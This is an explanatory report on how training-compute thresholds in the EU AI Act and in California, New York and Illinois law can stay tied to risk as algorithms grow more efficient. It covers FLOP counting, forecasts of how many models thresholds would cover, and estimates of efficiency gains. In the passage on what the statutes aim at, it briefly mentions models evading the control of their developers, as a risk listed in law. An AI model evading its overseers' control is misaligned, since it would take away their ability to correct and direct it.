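# Keeping compute-based AI tier thresholds tied to risk as algorithms become more efficient

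## What a training-compute threshold is and why its meaning changes

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, that determines which artificial intelligence models, or which of their developers, a set of rules covers. It is measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have each enacted a threshold that places a small class of very large models in a separate tier with its own legal duties.

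As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold comes to mark a higher level of ability. Suppose a legislature wants safety reports from anyone who trains a model able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Its advisers say that only models trained with more than 10^26 operations come near that ability, so the statute covers models above 10^26. A few years later, researchers have found better ways to train, and a company builds a model with the same ability using 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. Under the unchanged statute, the company doesn't have to file safety reports, even though its model poses the danger the legislature had in mind.

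The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary of August 2026, notes that models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules as a result. California's legislature expected something similar. In the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, the legislature stated that models behind the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

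### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it slightly more broadly as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The three state laws also count integer operations. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train one model.

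People often confuse training compute, a total measured in FLOP, with a computer's speed, measured in FLOP per second, partly because the abbreviations look alike. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26, which is ten times as much.

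Nobody has to watch the chips to get a figure. For most language models a rule of thumb is enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) on which the developer trains it. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Training then runs backwards through the network to correct the parameters, which takes about four more.

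Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations and exceed it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use this formula, with P in place of N, for some large "dense" models, in which every parameter helps process every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, analysts usually count only those. The annex to the guidelines also gives a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of its examples, an image generator was trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak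 speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

The annex also shows that training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another, with only 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

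The Commission accepts any estimation method, provided that the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%. For the model in the worked example, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. But a 30% error is small compared with efficiency gains that can shift the meaning of a threshold by a factor of ten.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then improve it with further training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only pretraining. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case, and that counting it would require developers to measure again after every revision. They wrote before developers were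 using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. But all three state laws include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to produce material that is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

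The EU count excludes some compute, including that used for safety evaluations and failed experiments. More importantly, a developer who uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. A distilled model's total can therefore be low relative to its capabilities.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

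The cost of reaching a given capability falls for two separate reasons, and they affect a threshold differently.

Better chips make each operation cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. Using an optimistic assumption about rental prices, they estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. As that cost falls, smaller companies can afford the run, and more developers cross the threshold. But the run still produces a model of the same ability, so the threshold still marks the same level of capability.

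Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves when researchers find better network designs, training procedures or ways to use data. One estimate in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* equates the gain for language models to a doubling of the training budget every nine months. As efficiency improves, a fixed compute threshold stops corresponding to the same capability, because models of a given ability need less and less compute until they fall below it.

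Effective compute puts training runs from different years on one scale by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a chosen base year. If methods in 2027 need only a tenth of the compute that methods in 2024 needed for the same result, then 10^25 FLOP in 2027 equals 10^26 FLOP of effective compute on a 2024 base. A legal threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would therefore rise to 10^27 FLOP of effective compute by 2027.

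A law could set its threshold in effective compute from the start. Heim and Koessler think effective compute tracks risk better than the raw count of operations but is much harder to measure. A developer can count its operations from its own records. To calculate effective compute, it must also estimate how efficient its methods are compared with those of some past year, and that estimate depends on which capability it uses for the comparison.

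Developers have so far used efficiency gains mostly to build more capable models, while continuing to enlarge their largest training runs. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A fixed threshold can therefore become too low and too high at the same time. More models cross it each year as training runs grow, while the abilities that first worried the legislature become available below it. Heim and Koessler find reasons to lower a threshold (better algorithms) and reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models above it pose little risk, or a growing number of small firms caught by it. The EU legislature named algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as grounds on which the Commission may amend the EU threshold.

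### Why lawmakers count compute

The main argument for using compute is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Performance on real tasks tends to improve as loss falls, but much less smoothly. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather abruptly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and people rely on them more heavily, which makes their failures more serious.

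Training compute can also be known early, because developers plan large runs long in advance and reserve the chips for them. Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, relies on this. A provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of when its model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that the model will. Test scores aren't available that early, since there is nothing to test until training has produced a model. A regulator that wants tight security around a model during training needs a figure that exists by then.

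Outsiders can also check how much training compute a developer used, because companies that rent out computing power know how much each customer used and can confirm it without seeing the customer's data or model design. Developers also have less reason to game a compute threshold than a benchmark. Cutting training compute while using the same algorithms produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little.

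Finally, a high threshold needs no special exemption for universities, start-ups and most small businesses, because they cannot afford a training run large enough to reach it.

Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider several of these advantages: how simple a definition is to apply, whether developers can tell before training that it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

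Some of these advantages weaken faster than others. Operations will be as easy to count and verify in 2030 as they are now. But cheaper chips reduce the protection for small developers, and algorithmic progress weakens the correlation between compute and capability, which is the reason for counting compute. The danger for a regulator is that an outdated threshold still appears to work, because developers keep filing accurate figures even though the tier contains the wrong models.

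Even defenders of compute thresholds treat compute as only a rough proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They were partly responding to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had questioned the link to risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete, and they largely agree with her that the proxy is crude. They propose using compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to decide what precautions they need. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission also considers compute an imperfect proxy, but the most appropriate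 one for now.

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure of risk, the less burdensome and easier to reverse a tier's duties should be. A developer wrongly included in a tier would lose some time if it had to file a report, but would be harmed far more if the law barred it from releasing its model.

### The thresholds enacted so far

Four laws now use a training-compute threshold of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, still gives the EU threshold as 10^25. The three state laws use 10^26, which first appeared in a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The table draws on California's SB 53, the amended text of New York's RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

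| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No revenue test | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise assessments of catastrophic risk | In force |
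| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework; risk summaries; disclosure statement filed with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework and yearly independent audit, both from 2028; disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

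New York and Illinois have thus enacted their thresholds but not yet applied them. IRMI, an insurance trade publisher, gives the New York date. The Illinois governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the later start date for frameworks and audits. The state laws mostly require disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the duties as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which fits the view of compute as a filter fairly well.

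The EU and state thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, crossing 10^25 creates a presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities". A developer can try to rebut it, and the Commission can decide to place a model in the tier even if its compute is below the threshold. In the three states, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law regardless of its capabilities.

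The revenue test does not fill that gap, because under all three state laws revenue matters only after a developer crosses the compute line. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how New York's legislature replaced its original compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue figure, but the compute line still applies first. A company with billions in sales has none of the state duties in the table if all its models stay under 10^26, and better algorithms make it easier to stay under that line.

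## Deciding what the tier is meant to catch

Whether that gap is a defect depends on what the legislature wants the tier to cover. The tier could be meant for a fixed level of danger, in which case it should cover every model able to cause a certain kind of harm, even after such models become common. Or it could be meant for the frontier, the few most capable models at any given time, whatever they turn out to be able to do.

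When a law passes, a threshold meant to catch dangerous models and one meant to catch frontier models usually cover the same systems, because only the newest systems come close to having the dangerous abilities. As algorithms improve, developers can reach those abilities with less compute, so a threshold based on danger has to fall. A threshold meant to track the frontier has to rise, because the largest training runs keep growing. Drafters can't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold until they choose between these aims.

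Researchers already disagree about whether existing thresholds should fall or rise over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

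### What the statutes aim at

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, without reference to what other models can do. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the term covers any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute significantly to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by engaging in certain cyberattacks or serious crimes, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

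Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition doesn't mention any harm, and the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. Heim and Koessler read it this way because, they argue, a legislature with a particular date in mind would have written the date down. On that reading, the Commission has to update the 10^25 threshold as the frontier advances. Article 51(3) supports this reading, since it requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art".

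Comparing models with the most advanced ones can let a dangerous model out of the tier. The Center for Data Innovation explains that a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 can rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. Suppose a model gives real help with making a pathogen, and two years later much stronger models exist. The developer could then truthfully argue that its model no longer matches the best, although it still gives the same help. The Commission can add models to the tier, but this may not solve the problem, because it must find capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to the same standard, which rises as the best models improve.

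Both laws mix the two aims, however. SB 53 attaches its list of absolute harms to a class it calls frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, describes the bill's vetoed predecessor as dealing with "the largest and most powerful" systems to prevent catastrophic harms. In the EU, the code of practice narrows systemic risk to four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

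After the veto, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), describes a useful threshold as a pragmatic compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. That is fair, but the compromise makes it easy to put off choosing an aim, because one number serves both aims for a year or two.

The Center for Data Innovation's own proposal has this difficulty. The Center asks Congress for a definition that follows the frontier, covers relatively few models, and rests on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. These requirements conflict once a dangerous capability takes little compute to develop, because many models will then have it, including models behind the frontier.

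### Why efficiency pushes in both directions

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show how the same technical progress produces both movements. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on computation. Hardware turns the money into b operations, and algorithms turn the operations into a level of performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

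Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's loss. Both functions improve over time. The spending needed to reach a fixed p falls, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance effect is the rise in p at a fixed i, which gives every developer a better model for the same money.

They illustrate this with three developers whose budgets stay constant: a large company, a smaller company and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, which none of them can afford to reach at first. After one round of efficiency gains, the large company trains a model with X. After a second, the smaller company can too, and after a third, so can the individual. By then the large company is far beyond X and may have discovered a new dangerous capability. The biggest spenders therefore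 tend to reach each dangerous capability first, and everyone else reaches it later.

The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

A danger-based threshold counted in operations should follow f_a and ignore f_h, because cheaper chips don't change how many operations Capability X requires. The frontier moves with f_a, f_h and spending. Later in the paper, Pilz and colleagues drop the assumption of constant budgets and find that the leaders' advantage grows, because they have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithmic discoveries to themselves.

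Some capabilities spread without a new training run. If a developer publishes its model's parameters, or a thief steals them, people who could never have paid for the training get the capability at once. A training-compute threshold of either kind can put duties on the original developer, but it doesn't cover those people.

### The same threshold after two years

Take a threshold of 10^26 operations that suits both aims on the day of enactment. Assume, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. After two years:

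Danger-based threshold: 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Frontier-based threshold: 10^26 × 4² = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of 144. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations at the end of those two years would be as capable as one that needed 4.5 × 10^26 at the start, so a danger-based tier has to include it. A frontier-based tier would exclude it, along with models trained with thirty times as much compute. If the legislature leaves the threshold at 10^26, it will end up nine times too high for a danger-based tier and sixteen times too low for a frontier-based one. Any number between the two resulting thresholds would still be too high for the first and too low for the second.

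The growth rate in this example is close to the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The efficiency rate is much less certain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the danger-based threshold would drop to about 2.8 × 10^22 in the same two years.

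### Reasons to lower a threshold and reasons to raise it

Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only the fastest pace at which a regulator might have to lower a danger-based threshold, because the harm a model can do also depends on the world around it. AI may turn out to help defenders more than attackers, for example in computer security, or society may get better at coping with attacks and failures. In either case a given capability does less damage, and the threshold can fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise. In the worked example, if better defences meant that only a model with nine times the effective compute could still do the original harm, they would cancel out the efficiency gain and 10^26 would remain correct. A given capability could also do more damage if attackers became more numerous or more skilled for reasons unrelated to AI.

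Better knowledge can also raise a threshold. Legislatures include models in a tier because those models might be dangerous. When testing shows that a generation of models poses little risk, the reason for including it goes away. Heim and Koessler therefore expect that a precautionary threshold, one designed to detect when models first become dangerous, will rise as understanding improves. They think it is most important to include models beyond the current frontier, since these may have unprecedented abilities that are hard to predict.

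This is probably the best argument for following the frontier, and it is based on concern about danger. But it holds only until testers find a dangerous capability. Models with that capability should then stay in the tier, and each gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed to reproduce them.

The cost of supervision is a separate reason to raise a threshold, since cheaper computation leaves the regulator with more developers to supervise. Heim and Koessler accept this reason but warn that raising the threshold for it means accepting a higher level of risk for society. They suspect that the mention of hardware efficiency in Article 51(3) may reflect a misunderstanding, because hardware efficiency affects the cost of supervision and not how dangerous a model is. The article also leaves out better knowledge of risk and changes in society's defences, two of their main reasons for changing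 the threshold.

### How many models a threshold would cover

A frontier-based tier is supposed to stay small. Forecasters expect that under a fixed number it won't.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses data from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models to model how each year's releases to 2028 might be spread across amounts of training compute. It then counts the models above each threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run in each year from investment, hardware prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of the year's other models will be distributed below that of the largest run in the pattern seen since 2010.

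| Forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | – | 235 (61–528) |

The brackets around Kumar and Manning's figures give 90% confidence intervals. Epoch AI's brackets instead give the range between a scenario in which investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion and one in which it reaches about $1 trillion by 2030.

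The two forecasts agree well for the turn of 2027, but both depend on the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI's count then rises faster, reaching about 80 models above 10^26 operations by 2028, roughly a year before Kumar and Manning's does. Epoch AI projects that a run of 10^26 operations will be average by 2030.

Both counts could also be too low for a regulator's purposes. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Counting each version separately, as a law might, would give a higher total. The database also omits many models well below the frontier. In 2025 it held 156 notable models above 10^23 operations, while Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that level.

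A threshold set relative to the largest training run may keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date from 2025 to 2028, with little trend. A regulator could manage that number, which is the main practical attraction of a frontier-based rule, although drafting one raises other problems. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, but its other scenarios have 3 and 56. If many companies can afford to train models near the size of the largest, even a frontier-based tier will cover many models. Nor is a steady count evidence that the tier tracks risk, since the rule would produce one whether or not the models it drops each year are safe.

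### What the 2026 data show

The forecasts are hard to check because public data on recent models is sparse. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's online list of models at or above 10^25 operations has 33 entries, plus 22 models that might exceed the threshold. The newest of them date from about mid-2025. Even if every uncertain model counted, the total of 55 would only just fall inside Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026. But the list is missing a year and a half of releases, so this count is no reason to reject their forecast. Many of the compute figures are also rough. When a developer gives too few details, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

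Even less evidence is available above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list and its September 2026 summary of findings give figures above that level for only three models: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The summary still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. Grok 3 had already reached 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025, and at the growth rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, the record should have passed 2 × 10^27 a year later.

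Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the figures, and they may also have changed how they use compute. According to Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but Epoch AI found that it used less than its predecessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, cites pretraining compute as a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering have both become more important. The paper instead uses a 12-month threshold to define frontier AI. It notes that time-based thresholds have problems too, and recommends that any legal definition be open to change.

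A frontier-based threshold has its own problem if the most capable model is no longer the one with the largest training run. It would also halve the three states' threshold today, which its supporters may not expect, if it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest known run. One tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^25 operations.

### Whether stronger defenders make the frontier enough

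Part of the case for a frontier-based tier depends on the largest developers being able to protect everyone else. Because of the performance effect, they always have better models than the people who catch up with them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could use this lead defensively, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even where performance has stopped improving, a large company can run far more copies of a model than an attacker can. If this defence works, a capability is dangerous mainly while it is new, and a regulator can let older models leave the tier.

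Pilz and colleagues don't think a defender with a better model can always counter an attacker with a weaker one. Some fields favour the attacker so strongly that a better model helps the defender little. Their example is a highly capable model for predicting protein structures, which may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. Defence also depends on the size of the defender's lead, which is large against an individual but much smaller against an authoritarian state or a well-funded company. The lead also shrinks as a field approaches the best performance possible.

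Governments might also have to pay for building the defences, because large developers may not do it unprompted. An automated cyberdefence system could need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. Protecting people from manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages.

Other researchers doubt that the lead lasts long enough. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that rules on compute may affect when a capability becomes widely available more than whether it does, so society has to use the time to prepare. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that rules designed for frontier systems can miss small models with dangerous capabilities. It also describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models that can do AI research rapidly cut the compute needed to reproduce dangerous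 abilities. The paper urges scepticism about how far this will go, but if it happens, progress at the frontier will shorten the time to build defences.

The defence argument therefore has to be made separately for each danger. It is fairly strong for cyberattacks, where defenders can run the same tools first. It is weak for biological weapons, although governments have other defences against them that don't depend on better AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. SB 53 uses a single compute threshold for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so California can't relax it for a danger it has learned to manage without relaxing it for the others.

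A legislature that cares about both new and familiar dangers would do better with two thresholds. A frontier-based threshold could trigger information-gathering duties, such as testing new models for unknown abilities and reporting the results. When those tests reveal a serious danger, a second, lower threshold could apply security and incident-reporting duties to every developer able to reproduce it. The regulator would lower this second threshold as the compute needed to reproduce the danger fell.

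## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

To lower a threshold at the right pace, a regulator has to know how fast algorithms improve. The usual measure is the efficiency rate, g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. At g = 3, if a model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train today, a developer can match it with 3 × 10^25 a year from now. Many researchers report a halving time instead, meaning the number of months, h, in which the required compute halves. The two are easy to convert:

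g = 2^(12/h)

A halving time of eight months gives 2.8, which people usually round to threefold. A halving time of two months gives 64.

Published estimates of g for language models run from about 1.6 to 60. Some come from statistical fits to published models, some from benchmark scores and some from controlled experiments. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress.

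### Early estimates from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 design. On ImageNet, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs from scratch, mostly using public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and each pass took half as much compute.

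A 44-fold fall over seven years is a halving every 16 months, or g ≈ 1.7. The method has the advantage of needing only a fixed target and a count of operations, with no statistical model. But the result depends a good deal on the starting point. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A small change to how quickly the newer models adjusted their parameters also often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

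Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticises the method for being sensitive to the exact benchmark and target. In the research behind it, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers and found a halving time of nine months, or g ≈ 2.5. The 95% confidence interval was 4 to 25 months, or g from 8 down to 1.4. These figures are mainly of historical interest for regulating language models, but the most widely cited estimate for language models is based on the same statistical approach.

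### Separating better algorithms from more compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compiles results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model, it records the publication date, parameter count, amount of training data and a score for how well the model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

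Newer models usually had better algorithms and more compute, so a simple comparison of old and new can't tell the two apart. Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss L from its parameters N and training tokens D, and added the publication year Y:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y0 is a reference year, and the regression estimates the constants A, B, α, β, a and b. N_eff and D_eff are the effective model size and effective data, meaning the model size and data that a developer using the methods of year Y0 would have needed to reach the same loss. If a and b were zero, methods would never improve, and loss would depend only on model size and data.

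The regression can separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods because the models differ in both budget and year. Models from the same year with different budgets show how much loss falls with compute, while models of similar size from different years show how much it falls with time. In the regression, the fall over time counts as the effect of better methods.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data, so the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add. If effective model size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles 1.5 times a year, or once every eight months.

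Ho and colleagues also found a halving time of roughly eight months, which is the source of the familiar estimate of a threefold fall each year. The first version of their paper gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024 gave a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, so g could lie between 1.5 and 64. The estimated halving time also depends on the choice of equation. Their preferred equation gave 6.1 months (g ≈ 3.9), while pooling the results of many equations gave 7.5 months (g ≈ 3.0).

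The estimate is uncertain partly because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard for the regression to separate their effects. The equation also treats every lab as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, has argued that this false assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this criticism could be devastating.

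A regulator should also be careful about extending the trend. Continued from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, but Ho and colleagues saw no gain that large between any two models in their data. They warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that an extremely small model trained with every modern innovation could match a much larger one. The estimate is therefore much stronger support for lowering a threshold by a factor of three or ten than by a factor of ten thousand.

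The study also leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It measures how well models predict text, while legislatures worry about what a model can help someone do.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Benchmarks come closer to that concern, but most of them are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

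score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models tested only on easy benchmarks and models tested only on hard ones can be placed on the same scale because other models were tested on both.

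To estimate an efficiency rate, Epoch AI combines capability scores with estimates of training compute and separates the gains from more compute from the gains from better software. The main calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with confidence intervals that ran from twofold to fiftyfold across families of models. A simpler regression on the same kind of data gave twentyfold. Direct comparisons between models gave a central figure of tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold.

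A single capability score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a software-engineering benchmark than expected from their overall scores, and worse on one that used images. The compute needed for a specialised dangerous ability may therefore fall faster or slower than the average for all benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the ECI moved to a new statistical model in November 2026. The efficiency rates above use the earlier scores.

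Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would take) that a model completes about half the time. Within two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they found that the logarithm of the time horizon rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both. This let them subtract the effect of compute from the overall trend, and they attribute about 3.5-fold a year to better algorithms.

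The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher matched models' scores on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with Epoch AI's estimates of their compute. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less and less compute. The slope of the line shows how fast the compute needed for that level fell.

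Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gave about sixtyfold a year, and taking the median gave sixteenfold. Scher expected about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. The sixtyfold at the top of the range in *The Closing Window* is therefore a weighted average of noisy slopes, not Scher's forecast.

One objection in the post's online discussion was that the result depends heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models with unusually large training runs for their scores. If the first model to reach a level used more compute than necessary, the next one makes progress look very fast. Scher replied that compute also fell steeply, by 16- to 26-fold a year, at three levels that include neither model.

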